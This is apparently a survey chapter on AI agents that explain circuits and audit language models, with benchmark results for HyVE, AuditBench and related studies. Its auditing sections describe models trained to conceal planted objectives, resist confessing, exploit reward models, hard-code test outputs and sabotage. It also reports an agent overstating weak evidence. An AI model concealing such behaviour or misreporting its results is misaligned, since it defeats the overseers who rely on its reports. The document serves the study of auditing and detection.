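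Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold the results of the two steps. Compiled models like this one are a poor test because most of their weights are zero and nothing is in superposition.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to use the same circuits. They assigned each step of the program to a component of a new model with spare attention heads, then trained the model to meet three requirements. First, it must give the right answers. Second, it must respond to patching as the program would. Replacing the MLP's activations on c, x, a with those on x, c, c makes the signal 1, 0, 0, so the output must change to 1, 1/2, 1/3. Third, patching any component outside the circuit must leave the answer unchanged. Without the third requirement, components outside the intended circuit took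 over some of the computation.

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until the models passed both patching tests every time on held-out data. The resulting weights look much more like those of a normally trained model than the compiled weights do, and ACDC's behaviour on these models is also closer to its behaviour on a normal one. But their gradients are unusually small, which may explain why plain EAP did badly on them. When the researchers set activations to zero (zero ablation) instead of patching them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though zero ablation is also known to be unreliable.

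### AgenticInterpBench

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 of these models to test how well agents explain circuits. An agent receives the circuit's components and five input-output examples, but no description of the task. It must give each component a tag and a short description, then say what the whole circuit computes. The researchers left out the IOI circuit because agents can recall the published roles of its heads.

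There are 163 components, about two per circuit. Khan and colleagues traced each one back to the line of the program it implements and gave it one of five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals into one | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property and writes yes or no | MLP | 15 |
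| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, such as by counting | Attention | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

Always answering "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. A component's name also shows whether it is an MLP layer or an attention head. Using that to answer "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%.

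Tags are easy to mark, but the written answers need judges. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated the component descriptions as wrong, partly right or correct (0, 0.5 or 1) and the task descriptions as wrong or correct. The benchmark keeps the lower of the two ratings, on the grounds that accepting a false claim about a mechanism does more harm than undervaluing an incomplete one. Under this rule, GPT-5.4's task descriptions passed 63% of the time, compared with 73% under one judge alone and 67% under the other. Each judge rated its own model's task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the four models in the same order.

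To find out whether the judges could be trusted, two people rated the answers for 10 tasks without knowing which model had written them. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each pass half the answers and agree on 90% of them, κ is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. For ratings with three levels, the researchers used a version that counts a disagreement between "wrong" and "correct" more heavily than one between neighbouring levels.

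| What was rated | Between the two people | Between people and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Task descriptions | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Whether a test plan was sound | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The second column of figures compares the lower human rating with the lower model rating. On descriptions of components, model judges agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, and on tasks somewhat less well. This is good evidence for using model judges, at least when they are given the right answer, as they were here. Even people found it much harder to decide whether an experiment tests a hypothesis.

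### HyVE and the running fraction

Khan and colleagues also built an agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which works through the components one by one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it explained the MLP layer in the running-fraction circuit as follows:

1. **Observation.** The agent wrote code to record the layer's output on different tokens. Outputs for "x" lay about 2.65 from those for other letters, which lay within 0.07 of one another.
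2. **Hypothesis.** It proposed that the layer detects whether the current token is "x".
3. **Validation.** It replaced the layer's output on an "x" with the output on a "c". This produced 97% of the change expected if the token itself had been different. The reverse patch produced 99%.
4. **Classification.** It chose the tag "indicator", which was correct. HyVE shows the agent the list of tags only at this stage, so that the tags can't shape its hypotheses.
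5. **Summary.** After both components, it concluded that the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that equal "x".

The agent has five attempts to get its code working in each of steps 1 and 3. If a test refutes the hypothesis, the agent returns to step 2, and it can test up to three hypotheses in total. It must treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.

A description of the attention head in the same circuit was right that the head computes the running fraction, but wrong that it attends more to the x's. The head must attend uniformly, because extra weight on the x's would make it overstate the fraction. The proposed test of the description was to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the answers got worse. They would get worse under either attention pattern, so the test couldn't distinguish between the two, whereas reading the attention weights would have.

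### Good plans and broken code

The table shows the results for four models. People rated the test plans from 0 to 2 on the 10-task sample, and the other scores cover the whole benchmark.

| Model | Tags | Component descriptions | Task descriptions | Code that ran | Test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
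| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Guess by component type | 0.64 | – | – | – | – |
| Always "mapper" | 0.44 | – | – | – | – |

All four models easily beat the simplest guess, but Qwen beat the guess based on component type by only three points, while the best model beat it by 15. The descriptions are more informative than the tag scores, which barely reflect how much worse Qwen's descriptions were than the other models'.

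In the sample, 94% of the three commercial models' hypotheses followed fully from what the models had observed, compared with 41% of Qwen's. Weaker hypotheses tended to include unsupported details. For example, in a spam-detection circuit, an agent saw only that an MLP layer was strongly active at every position. It proposed that the layer combined features from earlier tokens, then planned a test that did not address this claim.

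GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Claude's plans were weaker, but its code almost always ran. Most errors were mundane, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and positions that were off by one because of the start-of-text marker. Better tools could prevent many of them.

It is less clear how much the errors affected the results. If each attempt failed independently 48% of the time, all five would fail in fewer than 3% of cases. Presumably, GPT-5.4's failures clustered on certain experiments, or its code ran without measuring what the plan required. When Khan and colleagues repeated the test on 31 tasks, Gemini's success rate was only 64%, but it still described 86% of those tasks correctly.

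Removing stages from HyVE gives better evidence. The figures are for task descriptions:

| Model | Full HyVE | Without observation | Without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Removing validation lowered scores by 10 to 14 points for Claude and Gemini, whose code usually ran, and barely changed them for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. This fits the idea that GPT-5.4's good plans rarely produced usable evidence. Scores varied by up to five points between repeated runs on the smaller set, so the small losses for GPT-5.4 and Qwen could be due to chance, but the larger ones for Claude and Gemini probably aren't.

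More expensive runs were not consistently better. A full run cost $148 with Claude, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $34 with Gemini. Newer versions of all three models have since appeared.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, running on the same Claude Sonnet 4.6, without HyVE's prescribed stages. It intervened on the model in 15 tasks, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Its task descriptions were as accurate as HyVE's, at 77%, but its tags and component descriptions were worse. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has studied the circuit. HyVE's instructions require an intervention, so the comparison shows Claude Code's default behaviour rather than its capability.

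### An addition circuit in Llama 3

Small synthetic circuits differ from real ones in ways that could affect an agent's performance. Khan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, a normally trained model, using a circuit that adds three numbers in prompts such as "A+B+C=". Siddarth Mamidanna and colleagues located the circuit in 2025 but did not establish what each component does. Khan and colleagues worked this out themselves through experiments on 99 prompts that the model answers correctly.

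Three attention heads each carry one of the numbers A, B and C to the last token. Removing the head for A cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%, and removing the one for B cuts it to 37%. Removing the head for C cuts it only to 75%, because two other heads can take over. Removing the first of these backups as well cuts accuracy to 41%, and removing both cuts it to 12%. The contribution of an MLP layer in the middle of the network is harder to describe.

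The other four of the ten components are decoys. Under the logit lens they appear to promote the right answer, but removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 99% or higher. The researchers kept them in the list to see whether agents would be fooled. Three people rated the descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
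| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude used the loop to correct its first explanation of the second backup head. It initially proposed that this head was the main carrier of C, because the head attends mostly to that number. Removing the head had no effect, so Claude rejected the idea and proposed that the head was a backup. When it then removed the head together with the other two carriers of C, accuracy dropped sharply.

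Gemini's component descriptions were narrowly the best on the synthetic circuits but by far the worst on Llama. Its main error was to treat logit-lens readings and attention to certain positions as proof of a causal role. This mistake seldom leads to wrong answers on the synthetic circuits, because every listed component does matter there and InterpBench's training discourages contributions from the rest of the model, which leaves little room for backups. HyVE's standard instructions also state that researchers have identified every listed component as causally relevant. If that line stayed in the prompt for Llama, it was misleading for the four decoys. It can't explain all of Gemini's errors, since at least three of its seven wrong answers concerned other components.

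Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on small known circuits will not give faithful results on large models. Their argument is about methods for locating circuits, and it looks weaker for methods that explain them. With half credit for partly correct answers, Claude scored 0.90 on the Llama circuit and 0.58 on the synthetic circuits, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.75 and 0.46. The Llama and synthetic results were judged differently, and one circuit with ten components is a small sample. But a head that moves a number to the end of a sum may be easier to describe than a step in an unfamiliar program, whatever the size of the model.

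Success on the synthetic circuits is also limited evidence that the agent would succeed on larger models. Each synthetic model runs a single program, whereas a component in a language model may do different jobs for different tasks. The agent is also given the correct circuit, while a real investigation starts with the output of a method like EAP-IG, which can include irrelevant parts and omit important ones. Adding decoys and trained-in backups to the synthetic models would test for the mistake Gemini made, and the correct answer would still be known.

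## Searching a model for hidden behaviour with internal tools

An agent checking a new model for hidden behaviour has to work out where to look, and there may be nothing to find, whereas an agent explaining a circuit starts with a known set of parts to study. Researchers test this kind of search with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a behaviour and not disclose it, and an auditor tries to identify the behaviour without being told what it is. Because the first team chose the behaviour, it can check the auditor's answer.

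Auditors can use black-box tools, which work only with a model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, such as SAEs, activation oracles and steering, which read or change its internals. White-box tools are worth using only if they help an auditor find something that questioning the model would miss.

### From human teams to agents

Later work builds on a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit the mistakes of reward models and to conceal this objective. A reward model learns to imitate human ratings, and developers use it to score a language model's answers during training. If it overrates recipes that contain chocolate, the language model may learn to put chocolate in every recipe. Four teams then investigated the researchers' model without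 knowing what to look for. Three of them found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026), and one technique that worked was inspecting which SAE features were active.

Expert human auditors are scarce, and they can't play the same game twice because they know the answer after the first time. Agents don't have these limits. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an investigator that could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won the same game in 13% of attempts. Like MAIA with its underwater picture, it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. The researchers then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts alone could account for this gain, since four independent attempts with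 a 13% success rate would include at least one success 43% of the time.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. In one run, the agent saw signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested this and confirmed it. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not hold for other models.

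Two other agents in the same work study only behaviour. One writes tests for a behaviour a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models. This was an easier test than the original game because the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

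### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on one model can't show which of them work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 target models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in a particular context, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

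The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcripts.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on transcripts confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One was to have the model imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other was a method called KTO, which also shows the model examples to avoid, in this case its earlier confessions, and which suppressed confessions more effectively. With 14 behaviours and two options at each of the two training stages,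 there are 56 models.

The investigating agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It works until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses. A model judge counts the run as a success if any guess matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, since a list of common chatbot faults would often include flattery, but the agent got ten guesses with every set of tools.

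### Success by tool

In every run, the agent could chat with the target and set its system prompt. Twelve other configurations each added one tool. Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the target. Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without a chat format. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Prefilling forces the target's answer to begin with chosen words. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts per call, and the tool runs them all on the target and returns the results.

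| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The sampling tricks helped only when a second model supplied many varied prompts, and most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on those with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% on those with KTO. By subtraction, it averaged only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. Models trained on thousands of articles about their own behaviour presumably reproduce parts of them when asked to continue a text.

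The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. One steering vector was the difference between activations on honest and dishonest answers. The other came from prefills that tend to draw out confessions. The table compares the average success rate with these tools to the rate with chat alone.

| Planted with | Trained against confession with | Effect of white-box tools |
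|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

The average combines tools with very different results. Steering towards honesty made results worse on every type of target. The other four tools averaged about 51% on the easiest group, 11 points above chat. Activation oracles and the prefill-based steering did best, and each beat chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target. On the hardest group, transcripts with KTO, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

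The comparison between black-box and white-box tools was uneven. The agent could call a scaffolded black-box tool repeatedly and give it a hint about what to try. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools took no input and returned a fixed report on 50 generic prompts. An agent that suspected something about reward functions, for example, could not request the activations on a prompt about them. It could therefore study the internals only as a single-pass system would. The results show that a standard report on a model's internals is less useful than many varied prompts, but they don't show what an agent could do if it chose its own white-box experiments.

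*Pando* (2026) also found small benefits. It used planted models that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. The agent sees ten questions with the model's answers, with or without white-box output, and predicts the model's decisions on new questions. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. RelP and related methods, which estimate how much each internal part contributed to an output, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. SAEs and circuit tracing helped little.

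### Two behaviours that chat missed

SAEs did make a clear difference in one case in AuditBench. The target, trained on documents, criticised proposed AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAEs. The report listed SAE features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the target showed its bias.

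Chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than 2% of comparisons, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from several hundred. The way the agent got from the SAE features to the right questions is better evidence that the SAEs helped. The agent also succeeded with other tools, in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

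No white-box tool helped with the model that reserved its praise for Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts. Both versions had the weaker training against confession. When prompted to write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced messages from users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The model had been trained to hide its behaviour but not what its typical users were like.

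### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a model judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools passed such tests but did little to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In models trained on documents, the agent found only about 15% of the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. When it used prefilling, it often made the target begin with words that the target would probably have written anyway.

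Some tools also draw the agent away from better strategies. Petri's conversations mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read its summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped the agent find one hidden behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But the agent found another, caring strongly about animal welfare, in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Steering the target towards honesty caused a similar distraction, because steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

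The remaining cause is that an agent can see the evidence but fail to work out what it means. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE report included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never gave the model a problem whose tests couldn't be passed honestly. Another model becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described exactly this pattern, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

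Some of the gap may come from the tests without an agent, since a judge that has the answer can recognise clues that an investigator has no reason to notice. A more capable investigator might also close part of the gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and much stronger ones are now available.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

All of these tools examine the suspect model on its own. A developer usually also has the version from before the last stage of training, and can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the change can be easy to read even on text that has nothing to do with the training. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their activations in a middle layer:

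δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Here h is the original model's activation, h′ is the fine-tuned model's, and j is the position in the text. The researchers used only the first five tokens of each sample. They then interpreted δ in three ways:

1. The logit lens turns it into a list of likely words.
2. Patchscope, a related method, inserts it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and records which words come out.
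3. Steering adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions.

One of the researchers' models had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

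An agent built on GPT-5 received the word lists and the steered answers, then tested its hypotheses by sending a limited number of prompts to both versions. Across 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it did more than twice as well as chat-only agents at naming the general subject of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at naming the details, which chat-only agents almost never found. No white-box tool in AuditBench helped nearly as much.

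Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its error slightly by representing something about baking whatever the text. When they removed the trace, the model got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as this explanation predicts. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. The method may therefore work much less well on the models that developers release, whose behaviour comes from broad training.

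### How the training method affects the result

If the traces come from narrow training, a tool's score in an auditing game depends partly on how the researchers made the target. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. (Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms", after laboratory animals.) The team trained 61 models of about a billion parameters each, using seven methods to plant three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They tuned the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

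The models still differed widely in how well activation oracles, steering and two versions of the logit lens could reveal the behaviour. Which training method made detection easiest often depended on the behaviour and the tool. Two patterns were more consistent. Behaviours were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original post-training data, which is closer to how such behaviours would arise in practice. They were usually much harder to detect in models that had learned them from another model's transcripts. These models are very small, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in larger ones, but results from one training method are clearly a poor guide to results from another.

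Training a tool on the suspect model doesn't necessarily help. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a secret word, and the oracles became worse at reporting that particular word. The word was present throughout their training, and they seem to have learned not to report it.

Models with planted behaviours can also have faults that nobody intended. While checking AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models finished their answer and then went on to write the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled. The cause was a bug in the KTO data, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An auditor who had reported this fault would have lost the game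 despite finding a real defect, because the fault wasn't the planted behaviour.

### Stronger agents and behaviours nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, tools for reading activations did not improve an agent's predictions. The paper used much stronger agents than AuditBench did, and studied behaviours that had arisen in ordinary training. To find them, Claude Opus 4.6 read 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users, and picked out unexpected behaviours. For each one, it then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

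In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random · max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. An investigation like this costs about $2 and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

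The agents under test had to estimate the probability that such an edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. When Claude Opus 4.8 assessed 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, adding activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit either. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool and found no improvement.

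A weak investigator can't be the explanation here. The tools' output changed the agent's answers, but it misled the agent about as often as it helped. The agent usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, without connecting them. A model judge found that the agent explicitly said one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

The contrast with planted behaviours makes sense, because an auditor trying to find a secret word can look for a concept that is active in the model but not mentioned in the conversation. In the Gemma case, the cause was visible in the prompt, so a report that the model was representing "max" and "min" would not have looked unusual. Barez and colleagues conclude that current internal tools bring agents no clear gains, but they cite this same study, so their survey isn't independent support.

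Defenders of these tools often argue that the tools are best at suggesting hypotheses, which the agent can then test by other means. The study examined four cases in which natural language autoencoders had done this. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because it was trained on data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 were given only a description of each behaviour. In every case, both models named the right cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a capable agent seems to need more help choosing between explanations than thinking of them.

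These results don't rule out white-box tools being useful in audits. The agents in this study knew which behaviour they had to explain, whereas an auditor has to discover it first. The agents also couldn't steer or patch the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. And every behaviour in the study had a cause that editing the prompt could reveal. Auditors need internal tools most when editing the prompt can't reveal the cause, for example when a model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test and didn't say so. Anthropic has used internal tools to investigate such questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, but it hedged most of its conclusions because nobody knew the right answers.

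## Scoring agents against published findings, and without an answer key

Agents that study real models are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the right answers for most of what happens inside those models. One solution is to have an agent analyse a circuit that experts have already explained in published research, then have a judge compare the two explanations. Researchers also test agents by replication in other fields, including astrophysics and machine learning engineering. Haklay and colleagues tried this approach on circuits, then examined what the scores measured.

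### Six published circuits

They collected six circuits from papers that describe the role of each component and sort the components into groups with a shared role.

| Circuit | What the model has to do | Components | Groups | Size of largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | Name the person who receives something | 18 heads | 6 | 4 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | The same | 14 heads | 7 | 4 |
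| Greater-than, GPT-2 Small | Complete a range of years with a later year | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 8 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | Predict the last letter of an acronym such as CEO | 8 heads | 3 | 4 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | Recall the colour of an object in a list | 27 heads | 3 | 11 |
| Entity tracking, LLaMA-7B | Recall which object is in a given box | 64 heads | 4 | 40 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, analyses one component at a time. It starts with 20 prompts for the task, along with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten of them. In each round it interprets the latest results, proposes several hypotheses and requests more experiments. Its instructions require it to use patching before it concludes. Once every component has a description, Claude sorts the components into groups without running more experiments.

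Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a single-pass system that used the same model. It received the output of every tool on ten prompts, including patches from ten randomly chosen prompts, and wrote its descriptions straight away. Both systems got three scores:

- Component functionality accuracy. A judge model, GPT-5, reads the description of one component and picks the best match from the published descriptions for that circuit. The score is the share of components for which it picks the right group.
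- Cluster functionality accuracy. The judge does the same with the description of a whole group. A group's score is the share of its components that belong to the published group the judge picked, and the final score is the average over groups.
- Component assignment accuracy. An algorithm pairs the system's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible match. The score is the share that match, and the descriptions play no part.

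Suppose the experts call heads A, B and C name movers, and D and E induction heads. The agent puts A to D in one group, which it describes as copying names, and E in another, which it describes as induction. Its cluster functionality is (3/4 + 1) / 2 = 0.875 and its component assignment is 4/5 = 0.8. If the agent had swapped the two descriptions, its cluster functionality would fall to (1/4 + 0) / 2 = 0.125, but its component assignment would stay at 0.8.

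The researchers analysed every component three times and repeated the grouping five times for each analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component. The agent did about as well as the single-pass system. Both scored fairly well but usually fell short of a perfect match with the experts.

Some of these scores are easier to achieve than they appear. In the greater-than circuit, all four MLP layers belong to one group and all eight heads to the other, so an agent can tell a component's role from its type. In entity tracking, an agent that always answered "value fetcher" would be right for 40 of the 64 heads. Claude also groups the components at each token position separately, which does part of the grouping in advance because the members of a published group typically work at the same position.

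The test also gives the agent little chance to benefit from its experiments. A judge choosing between two to seven descriptions needs only a rough idea of the role, and the agent's tools couldn't test some roles directly. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original analysis of the IOI circuit, identified four "S-inhibition" heads by patching only the path from each head to the queries of the name movers, which made the name movers attend less selectively to the right name. Haklay's agent could patch a head and see how the model's output changed, but not how another head's attention changed. Both the agent and the single-pass system could only infer this role from indirect evidence.

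### Errors in the answer key

Earlier researchers called head 2.6 (layer 2, head 6) in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label has some basis, since a head with no preference for the previous token would rarely reach 42%, and the earlier researchers were describing IOI sentences rather than text in general. An agent that accurately reports the inconsistency may still lose marks for it.

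The 40 value fetchers in the entity-tracking circuit are a clearer case. According to the published account, these heads attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 prompts. Head 15.5 attended most to the right object on 90% of prompts, but only 12 of the 40 heads did so on more than half, and head 14.13 did so on 2%. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first more than half the time. The label may describe what the heads do together, but it is a poor answer key for many of them individually.

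Later research can also make a published answer out of date. The original IOI analysis called head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small a "negative name mover", because it lowers the scores of the names it attends to, and suggested that it might guard against overconfident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that the head has a more general role, lowering the score of any word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

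Haklay's answer key for GPT-2 still has the older description. The key for Pythia lists three heads that lower the scores of words they attend to, each in its own group. Two of the three group descriptions differ mainly in whether the suppressed name is the right answer or the wrong one. An agent could describe such a head well and still have its description matched to the wrong group.

There may be no single right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly, and that one circuit can have several valid interpretations. Even the list of components depends on the method. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared the ten top-ranked attention heads in two versions of a model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lists overlapped by 0.67 when the software broke ties in a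 fixed order and by about 0.03 when it broke them at random.

### A right answer for the wrong reasons

The three scores use only the final descriptions and groups. For head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2, the agent tried sentences with other verbs, with three people and with companies instead of people. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't performing the action and promotes that person's name, which is close to the published role. But it added that the head carries information about position rather than about the particular name. This is hard to reconcile with the published account, in which name movers copy the name, and with the agent's own logit-lens readings, which gave the attended name a probability close to 1. A judge choosing among six descriptions could match this one to the name movers without considering the doubtful claim.

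The scores also give the agent no credit for testing its ideas on new sentences, which Haklay and colleagues regard as its main advantage over a single pass.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, evaluated the research process directly, using an agent that reruns the code behind a piece of interpretability research. One project it examined was another agent's attempt to replicate the IOI analysis. The circuit in that project retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so on its own it slightly preferred the wrong one. The replicating agent nevertheless concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, and a judge who compared only this conclusion with the published one would have passed it. Bai and colleagues suspect that the replicating agent was repeating what it had learned about the IOI circuit in training.

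An evaluator that saw only the final reports agreed with human experts on 26% of the reproducibility checks, while the version that could run the code agreed on 81%.

### Memory and informed guesses

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit without tools or web access. Claude listed all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads, both previous-token heads and all four induction heads by layer and number. It also listed the three duplicate-token heads, which detect a repeated name, but added two heads that the published account doesn't put in that group. GPT-5, the judge, also described the circuit from memory, but less accurately.

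This wasn't obvious from the agent's ordinary runs. Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's vocabulary, though a single-pass description of head 9.9 used the phrase "name mover". It wasn't obvious from the scores either, because both systems made mistakes on the circuit even though Claude could largely recite it.

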